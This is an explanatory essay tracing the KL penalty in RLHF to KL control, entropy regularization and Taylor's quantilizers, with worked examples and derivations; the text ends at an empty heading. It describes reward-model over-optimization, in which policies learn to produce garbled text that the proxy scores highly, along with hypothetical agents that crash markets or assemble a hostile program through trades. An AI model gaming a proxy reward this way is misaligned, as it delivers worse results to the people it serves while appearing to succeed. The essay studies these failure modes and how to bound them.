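# Where the KL penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback came from, and what quantilization had to do with it

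## The KL penalty and the question of its origin

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A second model learns to predict those judgements and scores each answer, and training adjusts the language model to get higher scores. Most developers also restrain the language model by subtracting a penalty from the score for moving away from an earlier, fixed copy. They measure this movement with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a quantity from information theory. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this KL penalty as the most popular form of restraint and says that most RLHF implementations use it as of 2026.

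The penalty resembles quantilization, which Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, proposed in 2015 as a way of limiting how hard an artificial agent pursues its goal. Both methods start from behaviour that people have some reason to trust and allow only a limited departure from it. The likeness doesn't show that one came from the other, because engineers trying to stop a model from producing garbled text and theorists worried about runaway agents could have arrived at similar remedies separately.

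### From comparisons to a reward

RLHF begins with a pretrained language model, one trained on a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Such a model continues text and doesn't necessarily answer questions. Lambert (2025) gives the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B, a pretrained model from Meta. It names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a convention on plant breeders' rights and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through RLHF and other later training, replies with two sentences about Bush and his terms of office. Developers often first fine-tune the pretrained model on answers that people have written. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes doing this with about 13,000 training prompts for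 InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3.

Next comes the reward model. People see two or more answers to the same prompt and pick the best one. Asking for a choice has a practical reason behind it: Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent marks on an absolute scale. The choices become training data for a model that takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and returns a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*). When people compare answers in pairs, as they did for Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the fitting rule is

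P(a person prefers *y*₁ to *y*₀) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₀)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards mean an even chance. A lead of one point means that the reward model expects people to choose the leading answer about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points raises that to 88%. Only differences matter, so the zero point is arbitrary and researchers fix it by convention.

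Last, developers train the language model against the reward model. The language model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (proximal policy optimization, or PPO, in all three of these OpenAI papers) shifts the language model's probabilities towards answers that score well. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is now a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, and its actions are texts. Developers can repeat the process by collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's answers and fitting a new reward model. The method improved answers enough that labelers preferred those of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

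### What goes wrong without a restraint

Training increases a proxy reward, a measured stand-in for what people want. The reward model is trained on a few thousand or a few tens of thousands of comparisons between texts of a certain kind, and it can be badly wrong about texts unlike those. Training favors any text that scores high, including texts that the reward model scores high by mistake. Over-optimization means increasing the proxy reward so far that true quality falls.

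Stiennon and colleagues deliberately over-optimized a reward model to see what would happen. They trained several policies to summarize Reddit posts, varying how strongly they optimized each against the same reward model, and asked people to compare the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, people liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions were anti-correlated with people's preferences, so summaries with higher scores tended to be worse. One post was by a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics. The over-optimized summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ends with swearing and "pls". The summary of a post about a landlord and a broken fridge was very similar and contained the same misspelling.

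### The penalty, term by term

The reference policy is the fixed copy of the model from which developers measure drift. Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues used the model produced by supervised fine-tuning, just before reinforcement learning began. Lambert notes that it can also be a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning, in which case it has already drifted from the fine-tuned model. Because the reference policy stays fixed for the whole run, the KL penalty applies to the policy's total drift from it. A trust region only limits how far a policy may move from its own previous version in one update, so many small updates can still add up to a large change.

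KL divergence is the average, over samples from one distribution, of the logarithm of how much likelier each sample is under that distribution than under another. Writing π for the trained policy and ρ for the reference policy,

KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(*y*) log [π(*y*) / ρ(*y*)],

with the sum running over all possible outputs *y*. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose that a model can give only two replies, one courteous and one curt, and that the reference policy gives each half of the time. After training, the model is courteous 90% of the time. The divergence is

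0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. It is also asymmetric, so it is not a true distance: averaging over the reference policy's replies instead gives 0.511 nats for the same pair. The RLHF penalty averages over the trained policy's replies, so it is largest when the trained model often produces replies that the reference model would rarely produce. If the courteous reply had started at 1%, raising it to 50% would give a divergence of 1.61 nats. If it had started at zero, the divergence would be infinite.

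Nobody can sum over every possible text, so in practice the training code takes the answers that the policy has just written and computes the log of each one's probability under both models. The difference between the two logs is an estimate of the divergence. Ziegler and colleagues accordingly put the penalty inside the reward itself:

*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log [π(*y*|*x*) / ρ(*y*|*x*)].

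Averaged over prompts and answers, the objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. The penalty coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence. For example, suppose the courteous reply has a reward of 1, the curt one has a reward of 0, and the policy is courteous 50%, 73%, 90% or 100% of the time.

| Share of courteous replies | Expected reward | KL (nats) | Objective, β = 0.1 | Objective, β = 1 | Objective, β = 10 |
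|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (reference) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.50** |
| 73% | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.72 | **0.62** | −0.37 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.53 | −2.78 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.69 | **0.93** | 0.31 | −5.93 |

Bold type marks the best value in each of the last three columns.

When β is small, training maximizes reward almost as if there were no penalty. Intermediate values balance reward against divergence, and when β is large, the policy stays close to where it started because hardly any gain in reward outweighs the penalty. The penalty limits how far the policy can exploit the reward model's mistakes, but it doesn't correct them, and it also limits real improvements.

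### Three candidate sources

Three bodies of work could have supplied the KL penalty. KL control is a branch of stochastic optimal control in which an agent maximizes reward minus its KL divergence from a prior policy. Entropy-regularized reinforcement learning adds a bonus for keeping action choices random, which is equivalent to a KL penalty towards the uniform distribution. Mild optimization aims to build agents that pursue a goal without pushing it to its extreme. It includes Taylor's quantilizer, which samples from the top fraction of a trusted distribution instead of taking the best action. The worry behind the quantilizer is similar to the one raised by the gymnastics summary. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates it with an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

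Asking whether quantilization influenced the KL penalty raises three questions, which may have different answers. The first is whether anyone added the term to RLHF because of quantilization. The second is whether ideas about quantilization later affected the size of β or the amount of divergence that developers allowed. The third is what reasons people later gave for keeping or trusting the term. In the discussion under the forum post *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, one commenter values closeness to existing data as a protection against "Goodharting on bad feedback", which means optimizing a flawed measure until it no longer tracks what it stood for. Taylor could have given much the same reason. But a reason given after OpenAI had started using the term can't explain why OpenAI adopted it.

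### What would count as evidence

The mathematical form is the easiest evidence to check. RLHF multiplies a log ratio by a coefficient and subtracts it from the reward, which is the objective of KL control with the names changed. A quantilizer ranks actions and cuts off all but the top fraction, and RLHF training has no such cut-off. The KL penalty also differs from an entropy bonus, which looks similar on paper but only rewards randomness. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to write positive text without the KL penalty, it wrote gibberish that the sentiment classifier rated 99.97% positive, with or without an entropy bonus. The text stayed readable only when the penalty kept the model close to a language model. But people can take a motive from one field and an equation from another, so a match in form is better evidence of where the equation came from than of why anyone wanted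 it.

A citation is better evidence of a method's origin when it appears where the method is introduced than in a long survey of related work, where it may be a courtesy. Ziegler and colleagues introduce the KL constraint as "following" two papers by Natasha Jaques and colleagues, from 2017 and 2019, and Stiennon and colleagues credit the 2019 paper where they define the KL term. Both groups were describing a method they used themselves, so later summaries are weaker evidence. Lambert writes that the penalty was first applied to dialogue agents and cites Jaques's 2017 paper for this. Ziegler and colleagues, however, describe that paper's rewards as based on music theory and associate dialogue with the 2019 paper.

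The reasons researchers gave at the time are evidence of why they added the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues say they added it to mitigate over-optimization of the reward model, which is close to Taylor's concern. But the similarity doesn't show that Taylor influenced them, since anyone who has watched a model learn to write nonsense for a high score would have that concern without reading about quantilizers.

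Paul Christiano, who has written on AI safety for years, is an author of all three OpenAI papers. If he knew of Taylor's proposal before 2019, the team could have drawn on it, but this wouldn't show that anyone did. Someone who chose the KL term could provide that evidence by explaining where the idea came from. A note or message from the time would be stronger evidence than a recollection years later, when the person may have noticed the resemblance and mistaken it for the idea's origin.

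### What a missing citation can show

Ziegler and colleagues cite no work on quantilizers, but that doesn't rule out an influence. They also cite nothing by Emanuel Todorov or Bert Kappen, two of the researchers who developed KL control. That idea reached them through Jaques's 2017 paper, which they cite and which has "KL-control" in its title. Ideas can also spread through conversation, or become so familiar that nobody thinks to cite them.

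How much the missing citation counts against an influence depends on how likely Ziegler and colleagues would have been to cite quantilization if it had influenced them. They discuss AI safety openly and cite work on debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling, so a paper on quantilizers would have fit. But the debate and amplification papers are by members of their own team, and people cite their own work more readily than that of others. The absence therefore moderately lowers the odds that quantilization led to the adoption of the KL penalty. The explicit credit to Jaques lowers them further, because Jaques's work is enough to explain the adoption. The reference list is weaker evidence about whether quantilization influenced the tuning of the coefficient, since researchers often settle a coefficient by trial and seldom cite anyone for the value. A bibliography from 2019 is no evidence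 about the justifications people offered in later years.

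## KL control and entropy regularization before language models

The objective that RLHF maximizes was about thirteen years old when OpenAI first applied it to human preferences. It comes from stochastic optimal control, the study of how to choose actions when chance also affects what happens next, such as when steering a robot arm or running a jet engine on as little fuel as possible. Control theorists usually minimize a cost, which is equivalent to maximizing a reward with the opposite sign, as reinforcement learning does.

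### Making control problems easier to compute

The standard model is a Markov decision process, in which an agent picks an action in each state and the action determines the probabilities of the next state. Every state has an optimal cost-to-go, the total cost the agent should expect from there if it acts as well as possible. The Bellman equation sets this equal to the minimum, over all available actions, of the immediate cost plus the expected cost-to-go of the next state. Because the unknown cost-to-go appears on both sides of the equation, with a minimization on one side, a computer generally has to search through the actions in every state repeatedly.

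Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006), got rid of the search by changing what counts as an action. His agent sets the probabilities of the next state directly. It starts from the passive dynamics, the probabilities that apply when nobody intervenes, and pays a cost equal to the KL divergence of its chosen probabilities from the passive ones. It also pays a cost *q*(*i*) for being in state *i*. Calculus then gives the best probabilities in closed form. Writing *z*(*i*) for exp(−cost-to-go of state *i*) and *p*ᵢⱼ for the passive probability of moving from *i* to *j*, the Bellman equation becomes

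*z*(*i*) = exp(−*q*(*i*)) Σⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ *z*(*j*).

The minimization has gone and the equation is linear in *z*, so standard numerical methods can solve it quickly.

*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) gives a small example in which an agent receives a penalty of 1 when a coin lands heads and none when it lands tails. The agent can bias the coin, but this adds a penalty equal to the KL divergence from a fair coin. The average total penalty is 0.50 if the agent leaves the coin fair and 0.69 if it forces tails every time. The total is lowest, at 0.38, when the agent reduces the chance of heads to 27%.

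On a map of the internet with 190,914 nodes, Todorov's method found shortest paths about five times faster than dynamic programming, the conventional technique. To get ordinary shortest paths, he raised the cost of each step until it far outweighed the KL term, then rounded the result down. The KL term made the problem easy to solve, but he treated any effect it had on the answer as an error to remove.

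### Control as inference

The name "KL control" appears in work by Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*. They studied the same class of problems as Todorov, but looked at whole trajectories instead of single steps. If *q*(*x*) is the probability of a trajectory *x* under the passive dynamics and *R*(*x*) is its total cost, the best distribution over trajectories is

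*p*(*x*) = *q*(*x*) exp(−*R*(*x*)) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. Bayes' rule has the same form, with *q* as the prior and exp(−*R*) as the likelihood of some evidence. Choosing actions therefore becomes a problem of statistical inference, and approximate inference algorithms can handle systems with far too many states for an exact solution.

One of their examples is a hunting game on a grid. A hunter can catch a hare alone for a payoff of 2, while a stag has a payoff of 10 but takes two hunters. The passive dynamics are a random walk, and a parameter λ, which corresponds to β in RLHF, sets the weight of the KL term. Two hunters each go for a hare when λ is 10, and cooperate to catch the stag when λ is 0.1. Ten hunters on a grid of 400 squares have about 10²⁶ joint positions, so Kappen and colleagues used approximate inference for that game.

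Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2010), in *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control*, objected that KL control assumes too much power over the system. The distribution it computes as best may be one that no available action can produce. For example, if random noise shakes a robot's position by a certain amount, the computed distribution can have less spread than the noise allows. By comparing joint distributions over states and actions, they found a connection to inference that holds for any control problem. The objection does not apply to a text generator, because its next state is the text so far plus the token it has chosen.

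### Deriving the exponentially tilted policy

The same mathematics solves the RLHF objective. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximize is

*J*(π) = Σ π(*y*) *r*(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*) log [π(*y*) / ρ(*y*)],

with π and ρ as before. Define a new policy by multiplying each reference probability by an exponential of the reward and normalizing:

π\*(*y*) = ρ(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*, with *Z* = Σ ρ(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β).

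Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

*r*(*y*) = β log [π\*(*y*) / ρ(*y*)] + β log *Z*.

Putting this into *J*(π) cancels ρ and leaves

*J*(π) = β log *Z* − β Σ π(*y*) log [π(*y*) / π\*(*y*)] = β log *Z* − β KL(π‖π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence in the second is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so the only optimum is π\*, the exponentially tilted policy. The maximum value of the objective is β log *Z*.

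In the earlier example of courteous and curt replies, setting β to 1 gives the courteous reply *e* (about 2.72) times the weight of the curt one, or a 73% share. Its share is 52.5% when β is 10 and 99.995% when β is 0.1. Two replies with the same reward keep their relative frequencies at any β, because the exponential multiplies both by the same factor.

To see what happens at the extremes, compare any two outputs that the reference policy can produce:

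π\*(*y*₁) / π\*(*y*₂) = [ρ(*y*₁) / ρ(*y*₂)] × exp((*r*(*y*₁) − *r*(*y*₂))/β).

As β goes to infinity, the exponential goes to 1 and the policy approaches the reference. As β goes to zero, the exponential grows without limit whenever *y*₁ has the higher reward, so all the probability moves to the highest-scoring output. If several outputs tie for the highest reward, they share the probability in proportion to their reference probabilities. An output with zero reference probability stays at zero for every positive β, however high its reward. At β = 0 there is no penalty, so such an output can receive probability.

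The formula also works one token at a time. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the reward for choosing token *a* after text *s*, plus the best value of the penalized objective from then on. The optimal policy chooses *a* with probability proportional to ρ(*a*|*s*) exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)/β), and the value of being at *s* is

*V*(*s*) = β log Σ ρ(*a*|*s*) exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)/β).

This is a soft maximum. It approaches the largest *Q* when β is small, and the average *Q* under the reference policy when β is large.

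### Entropy regularization as a special case

Entropy measures how spread out a policy's choices are: *H*(π) = −Σ π(*y*) log π(*y*). Entropy regularization adds β*H*(π) to the expected reward. Suppose there are *N* possible outputs and the reference is the uniform distribution, which gives each a probability of 1/*N*. Then

KL(π‖uniform) = Σ π(*y*) log [*N* π(*y*)] = log *N* − *H*(π).

If the reference policy is uniform over *N* options, the KL divergence of π from it is log *N* − *H*(π). Subtracting β times this from the expected reward gives the expected reward plus β*H*(π) minus β log *N*. The last term is a constant, so the KL penalty and the entropy bonus have the same optimum. For texts written token by token, the constant is subtracted at every step, so the match is exact only if the texts have a fixed length. Otherwise the KL version also subtracts β log *N* for each extra token.

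For any other reference policy, the KL penalty splits into two parts:

expected reward − β KL(π‖ρ) = expected value of [*r*(*y*) + β log ρ(*y*)] + β*H*(π).

An entropy bonus keeps the last term but drops β log ρ(*y*), which favors texts that are likely under the reference model. This explains why Ziegler and colleagues got gibberish from their sentiment model even with an entropy bonus. The bonus pushes the model toward choosing tokens uniformly, which also produces gibberish.

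Several methods use the uniform version. Brian Ziebart's maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards that would explain people's behavior. It assumes that the probability of a course of action rises exponentially with its reward. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2017) describes this as KL control with a flat prior that is improper, meaning its probabilities need not add up to one. The 2018 tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* puts Ziebart's later work on maximum-entropy reinforcement learning and Kappen's KL control under one framework with one objective. Soft Q-learning estimates *Q* from experience and uses the soft maximum with equal weights on all actions. G-learning, which Fox, Pakman and Tishby introduced in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015), allows any fixed prior, though they used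 a uniform one in all their experiments. They noted that a prior could also carry soft knowledge, such as that walking into a wall is usually a bad idea. A pretrained language model used as a prior carries far more knowledge of this kind.

### Penalties that move with the policy

Reinforcement learning also uses KL divergence to compare a policy with its own previous version. This use is easy to confuse with a penalty for moving away from a fixed starting policy, because the formulas look alike.

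| KL divergence from | Examples | Where long training leads |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed, informative prior | KL control, the RLHF penalty | The prior, tilted towards high reward |
| The uniform distribution | Maximum-entropy methods, soft Q-learning | Random choice, tilted towards high reward |
| The policy's previous version | Relative entropy policy search, TRPO, Ψ-learning | The highest reward it can find |

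The first two rows assume that β stays fixed.

Relative entropy policy search improves a policy in rounds and allows only a small KL divergence from the previous policy's behavior in each round. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) similarly limits the average KL divergence between the old policy and the new one. PPO, the algorithm in OpenAI's papers, has the same purpose but usually works by clipping. Once the probability of an action has changed by a set proportion, moving it further in that direction no longer improves the objective. These limits make learning more stable because the training data come from the old policy and are a poor guide to a policy that behaves very differently.

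Because a trust region moves along with the policy, small updates can add up. Suppose that each update maximizes reward minus β times the KL divergence from the previous policy. Every update multiplies the probabilities by exp(*r*(*y*)/β) again, so after *n* updates

πₙ(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) exp(*n r*(*y*)/β).

The result is the same as a single update with a penalty coefficient of β/*n*, so the penalty for leaving the starting policy shrinks during training.

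For example, suppose β is 10 and a model writes a certain garbled text once in a million answers, but the reward model mistakenly gives this text one point more than anything else. Under a fixed reference, the garbled text becomes only about 1.1 times as common, however long training lasts. If the reference moves with each update, the garbled text makes up 2% of answers after 100 updates, more than half after 139 and 99.8% after 200. The KL divergences of the 200 individual updates add up to about 0.05 nats, yet the final policy is 13.8 nats from the first one.

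In *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference*, Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2012) proved a general convergence result for a scheme that replaces the prior with the latest policy after each round. Their Ψ-learning algorithm comes from this scheme. In the notation used here, the average cost over *N* rounds exceeds the cost of any comparison policy by at most β/*N* times that policy's KL divergence from the starting policy. As *N* grows, the effect of the starting policy disappears and the expected cost falls to the minimum of the original problem, which has no penalty. The proof requires only that the starting policy give every action some chance. In 2010, Rawlik and colleagues had conjectured convergence to an optimal policy. They wanted the penalty's influence to disappear because they were trying to solve the original problem.

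In RLHF, PPO's limits on each update didn't prevent the gibberish that Ziegler and colleagues got without the KL penalty.

### Noisy estimates and wrong rewards

Todorov, Kappen and colleagues, and Rawlik and colleagues were all trying to make control problems easier to solve. They took the cost function as correct, and none of them gave safety or a badly specified reward as a reason for the KL term. Ziebart's inverse reinforcement learning starts from an unknown reward, but it uses entropy to model how people behave, not to restrain an agent. Jaques and colleagues describe Ψ-learning's updates as conservative and compare them with the trust-region methods relative entropy policy search and TRPO. Limiting the size of updates in this way is compatible with trusting the reward completely.

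Fox and colleagues came closer to the problem of over-optimization. Ordinary Q-learning estimates the cost of each action from noisy experience and assumes that the agent will take the action with the lowest estimate. The agent has often underestimated that action's cost by chance. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction has often overestimated the prize. Fox and colleagues used the KL term to keep the agent from committing too early to the action that looked best. On an 8-by-8 grid with noisy costs, G-learning approached the correct values faster than Q-learning, Ψ-learning and three other methods.

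In another of their tests, the agent walks beside a cliff. Each step costs 1, a fall costs 5, and one move in ten is random. Q-learning soon settles on the short path along the edge, where random moves sometimes send the agent over. G-learning keeps further away during training, because near the edge the agent would have to rule out downward moves, which takes it far from the uniform prior. Fox and colleagues valued avoiding costly accidents while the agent explores, which seems to be a safety benefit. The agent's costs are accurate throughout, though, including the cost of a fall.

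This difference affects how long the penalty should last. In G-learning, more experience corrects the estimates, so Fox and colleagues steadily weakened the penalty during training. In one of the noisy grids, the coefficient equivalent to β had fallen to 0.04 after 250,000 updates. A fixed reward model in RLHF keeps the same errors however many answers the policy generates, so collecting more answers gives no similar reason to relax the penalty.

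Jaques and colleagues took their derivations from Ψ-learning and G-learning but wrote that their own motives were different. One was that designers often can't fully trust the rewards they write by hand.

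## Quantilizers and mild optimization, 2015 to 2019

Taylor also started by distrusting the reward. AI researchers often model an ideal agent as an expected utility maximizer, which uses a utility function to give every outcome a number and picks the action with the highest average utility. If the utility function leaves out something that people care about, the agent has no reason to protect it and may destroy it for a small gain elsewhere.

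An older idea for restraining such an agent is satisficing, which means accepting any action that is good enough. A satisficer told to earn a million dollars could stop there, but it could also build a maximizer to earn the money, so the threshold alone rules out very little. MIRI presented the quantilizer in November 2015 as a formal version of satisficing that can avoid this problem. Taylor's paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, was a workshop paper at the 2016 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. She had posted the main derivation on a research forum in September 2015, according to *Quantilization*, LessWrong's index of posts on the subject. In 2016 MIRI also included a section on mild optimization in its research agenda for machine learning.

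### Sampling from the top fraction

A quantilizer needs a base distribution, a utility function *U* and a fraction *q* between 0 and 1. The base distribution corresponds to the reference policy in RLHF, so ρ can stand for both. MIRI suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them. The agent ranks all actions by expected utility and keeps the best ones until their base probabilities add up to *q*. Then it picks one of these at random, in proportion to its base probability:

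π_q(*a*) = ρ(*a*)/*q* for actions above the cut, and 0 for actions below it.

If the cut falls in the middle of an action, that action gets the remaining probability. A 1-quantilizer samples from the base distribution. As *q* approaches zero, the quantilizer becomes a maximizer, except that it can choose only actions with nonzero probability under the base distribution.

Suppose that an agent must choose one of ten trading plans. The base probabilities are how often human traders choose each plan.

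| Plan | Expected profit | Base probability | Probability under a 0.2-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1% | 5% |
| B | 14 | 4% | 20% |
| C | 12 | 10% | 50% |
| D | 10 | 10% | 25% |
| E | 8 | 15% | 0 |
| F | 7 | 15% | 0 |
| G | 6 | 15% | 0 |
| H | 5 | 10% | 0 |
| I | 4 | 10% | 0 |
| J | 2 | 10% | 0 |

Plans A, B and C make up 15% of the base distribution, so only half of plan D's probability fits into the top 20%. Now suppose plan A would crash the market, doing 100 units of harm that the utility function leaves out.

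| Agent | Expected profit | Expected hidden cost | Profit minus hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human traders (*q* = 1) | 7.21 | 1.0 | 6.21 |
| 0.4-quantilizer | 10.40 | 2.5 | **7.90** |
| 0.2-quantilizer | 12.30 | 5.0 | 7.30 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 13.60 | 10.0 | 3.60 |
| Maximizer | 20.00 | 100.0 | −80.00 |

Lowering *q* raises both profit and hidden cost, and at *q* = 0.1 the agent already does worse overall than the traders it learned from. The agent has only the profit figures, so it can't work out which *q* is best. No *q* helps if every profitable plan does serious harm, because the utility function is then a poor measure of which plans are good.

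### The cost bound

A quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution. This limits the damage from costs that nobody wrote down. Let *c*(*a*) be the hidden cost of action *a*, which may be zero but not negative. Then

Σ π_q(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ Σ [ρ(*a*)/*q*] *c*(*a*) = (1/*q*) Σ ρ(*a*) *c*(*a*).

So the average cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of acting on the base distribution, and the average cost of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times. This holds for every non-negative cost, so the designers don't need to know what the cost is. In the trading example, the 0.2-quantilizer reaches its limit exactly, with a hidden cost of 5 compared with the traders' 1, because all the harm comes from a plan that the quantilizer is five times as likely to choose as the traders are.

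The same bound addresses the worry about satisficers. If one human action in a million amounts to building a maximizer, a 0.01-quantilizer builds one at most once in 10,000 decisions, however much utility the maximizer would bring. MIRI's other example is an agent told to reduce cancer rates, which might do so by increasing deaths from some other disease. Because hardly anyone would do that, a quantilizer would rarely do it either.

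### Why no other policy does better

Other policies could obey the same cost limit, but Taylor proved that none of them gets more expected utility than the quantilizer. Suppose that a policy π must keep its expected cost within 1/*q* times the base value for every possible non-negative cost. Pick any action *a*\* that the base distribution allows, and imagine a cost of 1/ρ(*a*\*) on that action and zero on all others. The base distribution's expected cost is then 1, and the policy's is π(*a*\*)/ρ(*a*\*). To stay within the limit, the policy must satisfy

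π(*a*\*) ≤ ρ(*a*\*)/*q*.

This holds for every action, since any of them could be the costly one. An action with zero base probability must stay at zero, because if it alone were costly, the expected cost under the base distribution would be zero, and any chance of taking the action would push the cost above every multiple of that. Each action's probability is therefore capped, and a quantilizer gets the most utility under these caps by filling the best action to its cap, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one.

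The theorem assumes that the designer knows nothing about the hidden cost except its average under the base distribution. A designer who knew that plan A causes the crash would forbid plan A and maximize over the rest.

In January 2016 Taylor connected the result to Goodhart's law. She treated the utility function as an estimate of the true value that is accurate on average over the base distribution but may be badly wrong in places. If it overestimates by *k* on average, then in the worst case all the error falls on an action whose probability has risen to the cap. A *q*-quantilizer is therefore guaranteed at least its expected utility minus *k*/*q*, and the best *q* is the one that makes this guarantee largest. With *k* = 1 in the trading example, the best *q* is 0.4. If the best guarantee is below zero, the agent should do nothing.

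### Distance from the base distribution

For a quantilizer, the KL divergence from the base distribution depends only on *q*. Every action that it keeps has a density ratio of 1/*q*, so the logarithm is the same for all of them and the average is

KL(π_q‖ρ) = Σ π_q(*a*) ln(1/*q*) = ln(1/*q*).

A 0.1-quantilizer is 2.3 nats from its base, and a 0.01-quantilizer is 4.6 nats away. These values hold exactly, apart from rounding, when the cut falls between two actions. In the trading example it falls inside plan D, whose probability rises only 2.5 times, so the 0.2-quantilizer's divergence is 1.44 nats rather than ln 5, or 1.61. When there are very many actions and none is common, as with long texts, the difference is negligible.

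Taylor's proofs use the largest density ratio. KL divergence appears in neither the proofs nor MIRI's announcement.

### Where a safe base distribution comes from

The cost bound is relative to the base distribution, so it gives little protection when that distribution is dangerous. If the base has a 1% chance of catastrophe, the bound allows a 0.01-quantilizer to cause one every time. MIRI acknowledged in its announcement that the method depends strongly on how people specify the distribution.

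In *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), Adam Jermyn says a quantilizer needs a base distribution that can be sampled many times without ever producing a bad output. Nobody knows how to write down such a distribution, so he suggests training a generative model on human actions. But a very accurate model might be nearly certain what a person will do in a given situation, which would leave the quantilizer almost nothing to choose between. If the model is less accurate, some of the spread in its predictions comes from its mistakes rather than from the range of things people do. People could act more randomly while the model learns from them, but it isn't clear how they would do so usefully.

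Human behaviour may also be less safe than it looks. Suppose that half of ordinary actions eventually do 1,000 units of good, the other half do 1,000 units of harm, and people can't tell which is which. The good and harm cancel out on average, but the expected harm, counted alone, is 500 units. In the worst case, a 0.1-quantilizer could pick only harmful actions, with no benefits to offset them. MIRI listed this among the situations in which quantilizers behave poorly.

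Quantilizing also takes a lot of computation when *q* is small. An agent can approximate a quantilizer by drawing about 1/*q* actions from the base distribution and keeping the best, which means about a hundred actions for *q* = 0.01. For *q* of one in a million, the agent would need a more efficient way to search, and there is no obvious way to train one against a cost function that nobody can observe. One proposal was to guard only against cost functions that a model could learn. Another was a game in which a second system bets on whether an action came from the agent or from the base distribution.

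### Long sequences of actions

An agent that quantilizes every decision separately can move much further from its base distribution than *q* suggests. Taylor's example is a pair of independent games. In each game, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that much utility, and the base distribution is uniform. An agent that quantilizes each game separately with *q* = 0.125 always names two numbers above 0.875. The base distribution produces such a pair only once in 64 tries, so the expected value of any hidden cost attached to these pairs becomes 64 times as large. If the agent instead quantilizes the pair as a single action, it picks at random among pairs that add up to at least 1.5, and the expected cost becomes only 8 times as large. Quantilizing separately earns more utility, with an average total of 1.875 against 1.67, but loses the original guarantee.

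With *n* decisions, the limit on the density ratio becomes (1/*q*)ⁿ. To keep a sequence of 1,000 decisions within a factor of 100 overall, the agent could discard only the worst 0.46% of its options at each decision, so it would hardly optimize. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this, but when plans have many steps, the agent has an enormous number of them to rank.

Separate quantilization is acceptable if the total cost is the sum of a cost for each decision, because each part then grows by at most a factor of 1/*q*, and so does the total. Taylor showed why this assumption can be dangerous with the example of a trading agent that buys or sells one share every minute. Elsewhere, a computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the file as a program. A policy could trade so that the file contained the code of a hostile AI. Each trade would be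 only twice as likely as under random trading, so under the additive assumption the policy would be at most twice as costly. But the whole sequence would have gone from practically impossible to certain. Taylor didn't expect separate quantilization to produce such a sequence, and she asked whether some weaker assumption could permit separate quantilization while ruling out the program.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, took up the additive case in April 2018 and extended quantilization to finite Markov decision processes. In her version a hidden penalty depends on the state that the agent is in, and the penalties add up over time, with later ones counting for less. Let *d*_π(*s*) be the share of time, weighted in the same way, that policy π spends in state *s*, and let σ be the reference policy. The policy with the best worst-case result maximizes

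expected reward − η × the largest value of *d*_π(*s*)/*d*_σ(*s*) over all states,

where η is the average hidden penalty under the reference policy. A computer can find such a policy in polynomial time, so the problem isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. The policy can ignore the past and depend only on the current state, but in general it has to act partly at random. It also no longer has a simple description as a sample from the top fraction, because the agent can't always arrange to spend its time in whatever states it likes.

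Kosoy's objective has the same form as the one in RLHF, but she penalizes the largest density ratio, while the KL penalty averages the logarithm of the ratio. A very unlikely state can therefore dominate Kosoy's penalty while barely affecting the KL penalty.

### A maximizer with a few bits of output

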